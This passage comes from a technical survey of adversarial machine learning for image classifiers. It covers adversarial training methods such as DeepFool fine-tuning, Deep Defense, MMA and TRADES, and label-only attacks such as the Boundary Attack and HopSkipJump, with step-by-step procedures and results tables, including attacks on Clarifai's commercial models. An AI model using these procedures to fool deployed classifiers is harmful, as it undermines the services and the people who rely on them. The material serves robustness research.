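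Wu and colleagues extend this idea by attacking several copies of each image from widely spaced starting points and choosing which results to train on. At 8/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they report that their method improves accuracy under attack by more than 13% over N-FGSM.

Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking. Defensive distillation produced another by shrinking the gradients that attacks use by a factor of 10³⁰, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025). Other defences add randomness that makes gradient estimates wrong. If a defence contains a non-differentiable step, an attacker can run the real model forward and use a smooth approximation of that step in the backward pass. Rony and colleagues recount that Athalye and colleagues broke a series of defences in 2018 and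 that only the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues held.

Many early robustness claims rested on FGSM alone, or on other attacks that the defences could block without making the classifier robust. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, any ε above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can achieve that accuracy.

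### Training on DeepFool examples

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool and FGSM examples as training data. They trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes, at half the learning rate, on either DeepFool examples alone or FGSM examples alone. Another version of each network continued training on clean images.

DeepFool examples increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network (NIN), one of the two CIFAR-10 networks. FGSM examples sometimes reduced it. The error on clean test images also moved in opposite directions:

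| Network | Clean images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. To test this, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before training on them, and the network became less robust. A large enough perturbation can make a handwritten 1 look like a 7 even to a person, but training still labels it a 1. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on FGSM examples slightly improved clean accuracy on MNIST, but they combined the losses on clean and attacked images.

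The experiment shows that perturbation size matters, but it gives less evidence about whether DeepFool's directions are better, since nobody shortened the FGSM perturbations to match DeepFool's in size. Another important difference from PGD training is that the attacked images came from the original network and stayed the same for all five passes, so the network could learn to handle them while new adversarial examples appeared elsewhere.

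Measured robustness also depended on the attack used to measure it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained NIN on FGSM examples at a lower learning rate and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the improvement and did not show the loss of robustness after the first pass that the DeepFool measurements showed.

### Making the distance part of the loss

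Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, used DeepFool differently. They left the training images clean and added the length of DeepFool's perturbation to the loss. If r(x) is that length divided by the length of the image, the network minimises

Σ L(θ, x, y) + λ·Σ_correct exp(−c·r(x)) + λ·Σ_wrong exp(d·r(x))

The second sum covers correctly classified images and rewards a longer distance to the boundary. The third covers misclassified images and rewards a shorter distance, because crossing the boundary may correct the label. The exponential concentrates training on images close to the boundary. With c = 25, the value used for most of the smaller networks, an image at r = 0.05 has over 40 times the influence of one at r = 0.2.

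Minimising this loss requires computing how the perturbation changes with the weights. DeepFool computes each step from the network's scores and gradients, so Yan and colleagues wrote the attack as an extra network that shares the original's weights, and differentiated through all its steps. They fine-tuned existing networks this way and compared the results with fine-tuning on a fixed set of DeepFool examples. The table gives the average of r(x), with clean accuracy in brackets.

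| Network | Original | DeepFool examples | Deep Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.111 (98.3%) | 0.162 (98.5%) | 0.225 (98.7%) |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.205 (99.0%) | 0.263 (99.2%) | 0.284 (99.3%) |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.026 (79.7%) | 0.031 (80.7%) | 0.053 (81.7%) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.042 (89.6%) | 0.053 (89.9%) | 0.056 (90.0%) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.0016 (69.6%) | not tested | 0.0024 (69.7%) |

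Because these networks were both trained and evaluated with DeepFool, tests with other attacks are better evidence of their robustness. Under PGD, Deep Defense raised the accuracy of the small CIFAR-10 network from 21% to 45%, and that of NIN from 34% to 51%. That test used a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used. So the improvement extends beyond DeepFool, but these networks withstand only much smaller perturbations than a PGD-trained network does.

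### A separate budget for each image

Rony and colleagues generated new adversarial examples during training with DDN, their own fast ℓ2 attack. For each image, they took the closest adversarial example that DDN found in 100 steps. They shortened any perturbation longer than 1.0 on CIFAR-10, or 2.4 on MNIST, to that maximum. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained on clean images first and used DDN examples only for the last 30 epochs.

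They then attacked their DDN-trained network and the PGD-trained network published by Mądry and colleagues with three ℓ2 attacks, and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10, the mean length of these perturbations was 0.86 for the DDN-trained network and 0.66 for the PGD-trained one, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary network. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the DDN-trained network had 67.6% robust accuracy and the PGD-trained one 56.1%. The DDN-trained network also had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 89.0% against 87.3%. However, Mądry and colleagues had trained their network to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations. The comparison therefore shows that training in ℓ2 helps against ℓ2 attacks, but it doesn't show whether training on the closest adversarial example is better than training on the most damaging one.

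In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) gave a theoretical reason to prefer the closest adversarial example. They defined an image's margin as its distance to the decision boundary, and proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point increases the margin if the weight update is small enough. Lowering the loss at a fixed distance ε may not increase the margin.

Suppose the loss along one direction is δ − 1, where δ is the size of the perturbation and the network is wrong whenever the loss is positive. The margin is then 1. Training with ε = 2 might reduce the loss at δ = 2 from 1 to 0.5. If the new loss is 0.75δ − 1, the margin grows to 1.33, but if it is 0.4δ − 0.3, the margin shrinks to 0.75. Fixed-budget training is safer when ε is smaller than the margin, because it then raises a lower bound on the margin rather than only an upper bound, as it does when ε is larger.

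Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training adjusts the perturbation budget ε for each image. It runs PGD with the budget last recorded for that image, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the label changes. The distance from the image to that point becomes the new budget. The network trains on the boundary point if the distance is below a cap d_max, and on the clean image if it already misclassifies that image.

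Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. Fixed-budget PGD training with ε = 2.5 pushed some margins beyond 2.5 but left 37.8% of the 500 below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for MMA training. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, with all budgets and caps in units of 1/255.

| Training | Clean | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
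| PGD, ε = 16 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD, ε = 24 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| PGD, ε rising from 0 to 24 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

PGD training with ε = 24 learned almost nothing, with accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Raising ε gradually over the first 50 passes prevented this, as the theory predicts, because the budget then starts below most margins. MMA training was far less sensitive to its setting, and kept a clean accuracy of 84.4% even with a cap of 32, which no network could satisfy. At a budget of 8, however, its advantage over ordinary PGD training was less than one percentage point.

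### Why boundary examples can teach little

At the decision boundary, the correct class and a wrong class have equal scores. If the other classes have negligible probability, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score has magnitude 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Deep inside the wrong class, where a PGD example often lies, the magnitude is close to 1. Boundary examples also move with the boundary during training, so training on them may never expose the network to the worst attack possible within the budget.

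Training on DeepFool examples can also fail to correct a badly placed boundary. Suppose each image is a single number, with one image of class A at 0, one of class B at 1, and the current boundary at 0.3. The most robust boundary is at 0.5. DeepFool moves both images to 0.3, so the network receives the same input with opposite labels, and the two updates cancel. An attack with a fixed budget of 0.2 moves the images to 0.2 and 0.8 instead. The first is closer to the boundary and has the higher loss, so training pushes the boundary right, toward 0.5.

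Xie and colleagues proved, for two points and a single-layer network, that training on unconstrained boundary examples can't produce the most robust boundary, whereas fixed-budget training can. On MNIST, under PGD with a budget of 0.3, their DeepFool-trained network had 22.7% accuracy and their PGD-trained network had 93.8%. The two networks performed about equally well under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

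Their CIFAR-10 results favour DeepFool training against large perturbations, but are less trustworthy because their PGD attack was probably too weak. An undefended network kept 39.5% accuracy under that attack at a perturbation size of 0.03, although Carlini and Wagner had needed an average change of only 0.0092 to fool a different undefended network.

Researchers have proposed opposite corrections. Xie and colleagues shorten the longest DeepFool perturbations to the average length and then scale all of them by 0.9, which keeps more examples on the correct side of the decision boundary. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, move examples further across it. They run PGD once, then search the line between the clean and attacked images for the point where the wrong class leads by a chosen amount. *Boundary Adversarial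 Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) treats boundary examples as weak adversarial examples and uses them in place of clean images, alongside full-budget examples, to recover accuracy on clean images.

Ding and colleagues would answer that a stronger example doesn't help if the network can't yet classify it. Their measurements showed that fixed-budget training stops making progress on the images with the smallest margins, whereas a boundary example is always only slightly harder than what the network can already classify. When they trained only on boundary examples, however, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary, and the training examples got worse. Giving the clean images a third of the weight in the loss made it steeper again. To check for gradient masking, they also ran SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients, on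 100 test images. It didn't succeed on any image that had withstood PGD.

### What training does to the boundary

The clearest effect of successful adversarial training is a larger distance from images to the decision boundary. Mickisch and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ PGD examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format, and found that the average distance grew in ℓ2 as well as in ℓ∞.

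DeepFool's linear approximation estimates the distance from an image to the decision boundary by dividing the correct class's lead in score by the size of that lead's gradient. Training can therefore increase the distance by widening the lead or by making the scores change more slowly as the image changes. Multiplying all scores by 100 scales the lead and its gradient equally and leaves the boundary where it was, which is why defensive distillation added so little robustness.

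Carlini and Wagner's attack provides indirect evidence that adversarially trained networks have smaller gradients. The attack crosses the boundary only once its penalty weight c reaches about 2‖δ‖/‖∇g‖, so it needs a larger c when the boundary is further away or the gradient is smaller. Rony and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often require a larger c.

Flatter scores also make some attacks less accurate, which can exaggerate the benefit of training. On MNIST, DeepFool's mean perturbation more than doubled, from 1.97 for the ordinary network to 4.96 for the one from Mądry and colleagues. When Rony and colleagues kept the smallest perturbation from three attacks, the mean rose only from 1.38 to 1.69, so the true increase was probably closer to a quarter.

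Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier has to separate the boxes of size ε around the data points, not just the points themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes part of the loss to margins that grow more than robustness requires. With a large ε, the attacked versions of images near the boundary land among natural images of another class. The paper proposes using a less robust network as a teacher to pull the boundary back slightly.

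DeepFool fine-tuning and Deep Defense slightly improved clean accuracy instead of reducing it. Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger margins, which should reduce overfitting. Both methods used small perturbations and added only a little robustness.

### TRADES and additional data

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness explicit. It splits the loss into two terms:

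L(θ, x, y) + β·max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x+δ) )

Here p(x) is the network's set of class probabilities, and KL measures how much two sets differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

In CIFAR-10 tests by Ding and colleagues, a published TRADES network had 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 52.9% under attack at a budget of 8/255. MMA training, which adapts the budget to each image, scored nearly six points lower at 8/255 with a cap of 32. It was slightly ahead from 16/255 upward, but TRADES had the higher average over clean images and all eight budgets, 30.5% against 29.4%. Ding and colleagues point out that the two ideas could be combined.

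The second term in TRADES contains no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Ye and colleagues describe how semi-supervised methods use this. A teacher network first learns from the few labelled images and assigns provisional labels to the rest. The robust network then trains on all the images, using the provisional labels in the first term. Synthetic images from a generative model can enlarge the training set in the same way.

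It remains unclear which training images are most important to attack. Many methods, including MMA training and Deep Defense, concentrate on those near the decision boundary. *Robust Alignment* (2026) tested this approach by varying the perturbation budget separately for images near the boundary and for the others. Weakening the perturbations on images further away made adversarial training significantly less effective, so a method that neglects those images may lose much of its robustness.

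## The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label (2017 to 2018)

DeepFool, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack all compute gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the network. A company that offers a classifier over the internet does not share the network and often returns no scores. In 2017 Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently, usually one far from the original, and moves along the decision boundary toward the original, which is the reverse of the usual search direction.

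### Reasons to use only labels

Besides restricted access, another reason to rely only on the label was that defenders could easily stop every other kind of attack. Gradient masking stops gradient attacks. Randomness inside the network, such as dropout (switching off random units), spoils the gradient estimates that score-based attacks rely on. Training on adversarial examples from several surrogate models helps against attacks that use a surrogate, and Brendel and colleagues note that networks trained this way withstood nearly every attack in a 2017 competition. Defenders can't withhold the label, because the classifier's purpose is to return it.

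Label-only attacks already existed, but none was known to find small perturbations for photographs. An attacker could train a surrogate model on synthetic images that the target had labelled, but nobody had shown that this worked beyond simple data such as MNIST. An attacker could also move an image in a random direction until its label changed, but this produced perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

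Researchers had already worked on an equivalent problem, removing watermarks from protected images, in a literature that *SurFree* (Maho, 2021) traces back to 1997. Their methods included binary searches for the boundary and gradient estimates at boundary points, and the last method used random directions, much as the Boundary Attack does. *GuidedRay* (2026) still credits the Boundary Attack with introducing the label-only setting for adversarial examples.

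### One step of the walk

For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly from the full range. If the classifier gives the noise the original label, the attacker draws again. For a targeted attack, the starting image is any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class, including one that belongs to that class.

Let x be the original image, x_k the current image and d_k = ‖x_k − x‖₂ the distance between them. One step then goes as follows:

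1. Draw a random direction from a Gaussian distribution, remove the part that points toward or away from x, and scale the rest to length δ·d_k. Call the result η.
2. Move sideways, staying at the same distance from the original: s = x + (x_k − x + η)/√(1 + δ²).
3. Move slightly toward the original: c = s − ε·(s − x).
4. Send c to the classifier. If the label is still wrong, c becomes the new current image. Otherwise x_k stays.

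The formula in the second step comes from ARES, a library of attack code. Since η is perpendicular to x_k − x, their sum has length d_k·√(1 + δ²), and the division brings it back to d_k. Brendel and colleagues instead add the random step and then project the result onto the sphere of radius d_k around x, which has nearly the same effect when δ is small. After both moves the program clips pixel values to the valid range, so the distances are only approximate.

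The attack accepts only images that are closer to the original and still mislabelled, so the distance never grows. This is rejection sampling, which generates random candidates and discards those that fail a test. The test can be any yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether the correct class is missing from the top five, and it need not be differentiable. The distance measure is harder to change, because the sideways move depends on the geometry of ℓ2 spheres.

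### A walk in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two values, the original is at (0, 0), and the classifier gives the wrong label wherever the first value exceeds 3. The decision boundary is then a vertical line, and its nearest point to the original is (3, 0), at a distance of 3.

Suppose the walk has reached (3, 4), just on the wrong side of the line and at a distance of 5. With δ = 0.1, the sideways step is 0.5 long and follows the circle of radius 5 in one of two directions. One leads to (2.59, 4.28), where the label is correct again, and the other to (3.38, 3.68), where it is still wrong. From the second point, an inward step with ε = 0.05 ends at (3.21, 3.50). The label is still wrong there, so the attack keeps this point, and the distance has fallen from 5 to 4.75. An inward step of up to 11% would also have kept the label wrong.

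Near the end of the walk, only small inward steps succeed. From (3, 0.3), at a distance of 3.015, the better sideways step leads to (3.015, 0). An inward step of 5% from there would cross the line and restore the correct label, so the step must be smaller than 0.5%. At (3, 0), the circle only touches the boundary, so both sideways steps end on the side with the correct label. The walk can't improve on this point, which is the true minimum in this example.

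In two dimensions, one of the two sideways directions leads toward the nearest point on the boundary. In an image with d values, a flat boundary still has only one such direction, and a random step typically has only about 1/√d of its length along it. This is about 2% for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.25% for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. With gradients, an attack could compute the direction in a single backward pass. Without them, it needs a great many proposals.

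### Step sizes and the stopping rule

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. To set δ, it checks the label after the sideways move, before the inward one. If the boundary is roughly flat over the length of the step, about half of the sideways moves should still give a wrong label, as in the example at (3, 4). If the share is much lower, the boundary bends too much for the step or the sphere curves away from it, so the attack reduces δ. If the share is close to 50% or higher, the attack increases δ.

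The size of ε depends on the angle between the boundary and the sphere. The attack reduces ε when too few inward moves succeed and increases it when too many do. Wiyatno and colleagues give a target success rate of about 50% here too. As the walk nears a minimum, ε has to shrink, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

The reference implementation, in the Python library Foolbox, starts both step sizes at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5. It stops when ε falls below 10⁻⁷ or after 25,000 iterations. It blends the original image with noise until the label changes, which gives a starting point closer to the original than pure noise.

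The attack may converge to a perturbation that is not the smallest, because the distance to a curved boundary can have several local minima. When Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on the same image, the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. The starting point therefore had little effect on the size of the perturbation for that image.

Implementations of the Boundary Attack can differ enough to change a robustness result. The version in ARES is meant to enlarge its steps when more than 50% of proposals succeed and shrink them when fewer than 20% do. But the published code never records the outcomes this rule uses, so the steps keep their initial size. Because runs also end after 20 iterations by default, withstanding this version is almost no evidence that a model is robust.

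### The comparison with gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues used the same small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as Carlini and Wagner, and three ImageNet networks with published weights. They attacked 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet. For comparison, they ran FGSM with the smallest successful ε for each image, Foolbox's DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's code with its default settings. The table gives the median squared ℓ2 distance for untargeted attacks, divided by the number of values in the image.

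| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack found slightly smaller perturbations than DeepFool on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but larger ones on all three ImageNet networks. Its perturbations were smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack everywhere except on MNIST.

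Converting these scores into ℓ2 lengths requires a pixel scale. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, divide each change by the full pixel range, so that values run from 0 to 1. If the comparison used the same scale, the ResNet-50 score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for an image with 150,528 values gives a length of √(150,528 × 10⁻⁷), or about 0.12. DeepFool's score gives 0.11 and Carlini and Wagner's 0.18. The MNIST scores support this scale, since Carlini and Wagner's median there becomes 1.31, close to the mean of 1.36 that they had reported for the same architecture.

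Because the scores are squared perturbation lengths, they exaggerate the gaps between attacks. In actual length, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was at most 28% longer than the shortest median in its column, even though the attack uses only the predicted label.

A perturbation of length 0.12 on ResNet-50 has a root-mean-square change of 0.08 levels on the 256-level pixel scale. At least 97% of the changes are smaller than half a level, so if the original image has whole levels, saving the altered one as an ordinary image file removes them. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that such rounding made Carlini and Wagner's attack fail more often on ImageNet. The 2017 distances therefore measure how far away the boundary is, but an attacker who has to submit an image file may need a larger perturbation.

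### What the medians can support

The 95% confidence interval for a median runs roughly from the 44th to the 56th percentile of the sample with 250 images, and from the 47th to the 53rd with 1,000. Brendel and colleagues give no error bars or spread, so the gap of less than 2% in perturbation length between the Boundary Attack and DeepFool on CIFAR-10 can't establish which attack finds smaller perturbations. Comparing the attacks image by image would be more precise, but the paper gives only the median for each attack.

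The default settings matter more. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 medians correspond to perturbation lengths of 0.13 for DeepFool and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But Carlini and Wagner had found DeepFool's perturbations to be five times as long as their own on the same architecture. Different DeepFool code probably explains most of the change.

Carlini and Wagner's attack also improves with tuning. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) tried up to 96 settings on 1,000 images and got a median length of 0.14 on ResNet-50, about a fifth shorter than the 2017 result. That is still longer than the Boundary Attack's 0.12, although the two experiments used different samples of images.

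Targeted attacks gave a different order. There Carlini and Wagner's attack found shorter perturbations on all three networks tested:

| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8 | 30 | 57 |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 | 33 | 99 |

The Boundary Attack's median perturbations were 16%, 5% and 32% longer. These results support the claim that it comes close to the gradient attacks on ordinary networks, but not that it beats them, because each gradient attack ran in only one configuration. Brendel and colleagues also suggested that label-only attacks might work better against robust training, but they did not attack an adversarially trained network.

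### The number of model calls

The attack pays for its lack of information in queries. Brendel and colleagues counted the calls needed for ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

If an online service answers ten requests a second, sending 1.2 million requests to attack one image would take about 33 hours. A service that limits requests per user could make the attack impractical, even if its classifier had no defence.

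Most of these calls go into the last small reductions in distance. In one targeted run, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved toward a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 calls, people would see only the cat, but the network still returned "Dalmatian". The perturbation is still shrinking at that point, so a tester who wants to know the distance to the boundary has to continue, while an attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop.

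Default settings can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. An older version of the reference code, documented in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, allows 5,000 iterations with up to 25 trials each, or at most 125,000 proposals. That is about a tenth of the average number of calls in the ResNet-50 test, and the newer version allows only 25,000 steps. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) also describes the Boundary Attack's query efficiency as relatively low. Later label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump save queries by estimating the direction of the boundary.

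### Distilled networks

Defensive distillation was a good test case because Carlini and Wagner had already shown that it hid gradients without adding much robustness. Brendel and colleagues trained distilled versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and gave the Boundary Attack only the predicted labels. FGSM failed on both distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples close to the originals. With distillation, the attack's median score on MNIST rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³, which corresponds to perturbations 8% longer. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 13 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to an increase in length of about 50%, from roughly 0.13 to 0.20.

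Brendel and colleagues call these sizes fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. Their conclusion fits the MNIST results well. On CIFAR-10 the distance was larger with distillation, as it was in Carlini and Wagner's measurements, but a perturbation of 0.20 is still well below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The Boundary Attack therefore led to much the same conclusion as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but without access to the logits.

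### Two commercial classifiers

The last test used two image-recognition models that the company Clarifai sold as an online service. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but Brendel and colleagues gave the attack only the top name. They cropped photographs to 100 by 100 pixels, checked that the model identified each one correctly, and counted the attack as successful if the model then returned a different name or none at all. Getting no name is a weaker result than getting a wrong one, since the attack only has to make the logo or face unrecognisable to the model.

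The paper shows five successful examples for each model. For a few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the perturbations were about as small as on the ImageNet networks, with scores around 10⁻⁷. Most scores lay between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a root-mean-square change of 8 to 25 levels on the 256-level scale. Some of these images had slightly noticeable noise, but Brendel and colleagues judged most of them close to indistinguishable from the originals.

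They found the Clarifai models harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19. The models may have been more robust, or the walks may have stopped early. The paper doesn't report the number of calls for this test, so the reason is unclear. Ten selected examples can't provide a success rate, but they do show that an outsider could fool a commercial classifier without its gradients, scores or training data.

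## Finding the boundary's direction from labels with fewer queries (2019 onward)

The Boundary Attack discards any proposal that the classifier gives the original label, even though this label shows that the boundary runs between the current image and the proposal. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the labels of both accepted and rejected points to estimate which way the boundary faces. Within the first few thousand queries, it gets much closer to the original image than the Boundary Attack does. Most later label-only attacks try to estimate the direction more accurately, or use it better, with the same number of labels.

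### One iteration of HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump starts like the Boundary Attack, from a blend of the original with noise or from an image of the target class. Let x be the original image, and let φ(z) be +1 if the attack succeeds at the point z and −1 if it doesn't. Iteration t then goes as follows:

1. Run a binary search on the line from the current image to the original, and stop at a point x_t just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
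2. Draw B random vectors u_b of length 1, query the copies x_t + δu_b, and use their labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.
3. Jump from x_t along the estimated normal by ‖x_t − x‖/√t. If the attack fails there, halve the jump until it succeeds.
4. Start the next iteration from the new point.

The estimate of the normal is

v = 1/(B−1) · Σ_b ( φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄ )·u_b

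where φ̄ is the average of the B values of φ. Without φ̄, this would simply be an average in which the vectors that cross the boundary keep their sign and the others change theirs. All of them then point to the wrong-label side, so their components along the normal add up while the rest mostly cancel.

Subtracting φ̄ reduces the variance of the estimate. The binary search stops slightly past the boundary, so more than half of the copies may get a wrong label. If 80 out of 100 are mislabeled, φ̄ is 0.6, and the weights become 0.4 for those 80 and −1.6 for the other 20. Without subtracting φ̄, the estimate would also include 0.6 times the average of all the random vectors, which is noise.

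The copies have to be very close to x_t because the boundary's curvature distorts the estimate when δ is large. But if δ is too small compared with the gap left by the binary search, every copy gets the same label and the queries are wasted. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by the number of pixel values d. At a distance of 1 on CIFAR-10, each copy changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0015 of a level on the 256-level scale, so these settings assume a model that accepts unrounded pixel values.

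In the earlier example, the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is where the first value equals 3, and the current point is at (3, 4). If the estimated normal is exact, the first jump is 5 long and ends at (8, 4). The binary search back toward the original stops at (3, 1.5), so the distance falls from 5 to 3.35, compared with 4.75 after one good step of the Boundary Attack. Two more iterations reduce it to 3.11 and then 3.05, close to the minimum of 3.

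Chen and colleagues proved that the perturbation becomes perpendicular to the boundary if the normals are exact, the boundary is smooth and the step sizes are suitable. If the boundary is curved, the perturbation may still not be the smallest. For ℓ∞, the attack changes every pixel value by the same amount, following the signs of v, and the binary search clips the changes instead of blending the two images.

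Step 2 uses nearly all the queries. B starts at 100 and grows in proportion to √t, while a binary search takes about 18 queries on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five iterations, and a budget of 20,000 allows just over 40.

### Distances at equal query counts

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet. None of the networks in this comparison had a defence. The table gives median ℓ2 distances, with the Boundary Attack first and HopSkipJump second.

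| Network | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | untargeted | 6.14 / 2.46 | 5.45 / 1.67 | 1.50 / 1.48 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | untargeted | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | targeted | 7.83 / 2.53 | 5.91 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | untargeted | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
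| ResNet-50, ImageNet | targeted | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

The gap was widest at 5,000 queries, where HopSkipJump's untargeted perturbations were 11 times shorter than the Boundary Attack's on CIFAR-10 and 14 times shorter on ImageNet. At that point, HopSkipJump's median perturbation on ImageNet was below the usual ℓ2 budget of 3.0. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were nearly as short as HopSkipJump's by 20,000 queries.

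Attacks that use this many queries are practical against online services. Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes.

The Boundary Attack had reached a median of about 0.12 on ResNet-50 with an average of 1.2 million queries, though on other images. HopSkipJump's 0.84 is seven times as long, and Chen and colleagues report that the attack had not converged on ImageNet even after 25,000 queries. At these query budgets, HopSkipJump works well for finding a usable adversarial example but gives only a loose upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

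### Why large images need so many queries

The slow convergence on ImageNet follows largely from the number of pixel values. Suppose the boundary is flat and x_t lies exactly on it. A random unit vector in d dimensions has a component along the normal with an average size of about √(2/(πd)). The labels give all these components the same sign, so averaging B vectors preserves that amount. The other components point in random directions, and their average has a length of about 1/√B. If a is the squared ratio of the two lengths, then

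a = 2B/(πd) and cos(v, normal) ≈ √( a/(1+a) )

| Queries B | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 224-by-224 colour image (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 queries, the estimate is about 66 degrees off the true normal on CIFAR-10 and 86 degrees off on the larger image. That image has 49 times as many values, so matching the CIFAR-10 accuracy takes 49 times as many queries, or 49,000 per estimate.

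Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1, the current point is at distance 10, and the attack jumps a distance of 10. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.41, the binary search ends at distance 2.8. If the cosine is 0.065, it ends at 8.6, because most of the jump goes sideways. Later iterations gain even less because the jumps get shorter. At seven times the minimum distance, the 40th iteration on a 224-by-224 image uses over 600 queries and shortens the perturbation by only about 4%.

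### Sampling from a smaller space

If d is too large, the attacker can draw the random vectors from a space with fewer dimensions, as *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) did within HopSkipJump. If the smaller space has n dimensions and contains a share ρ of the normal's length, the expected cosine is ρ times what it would be if the full space had n dimensions.

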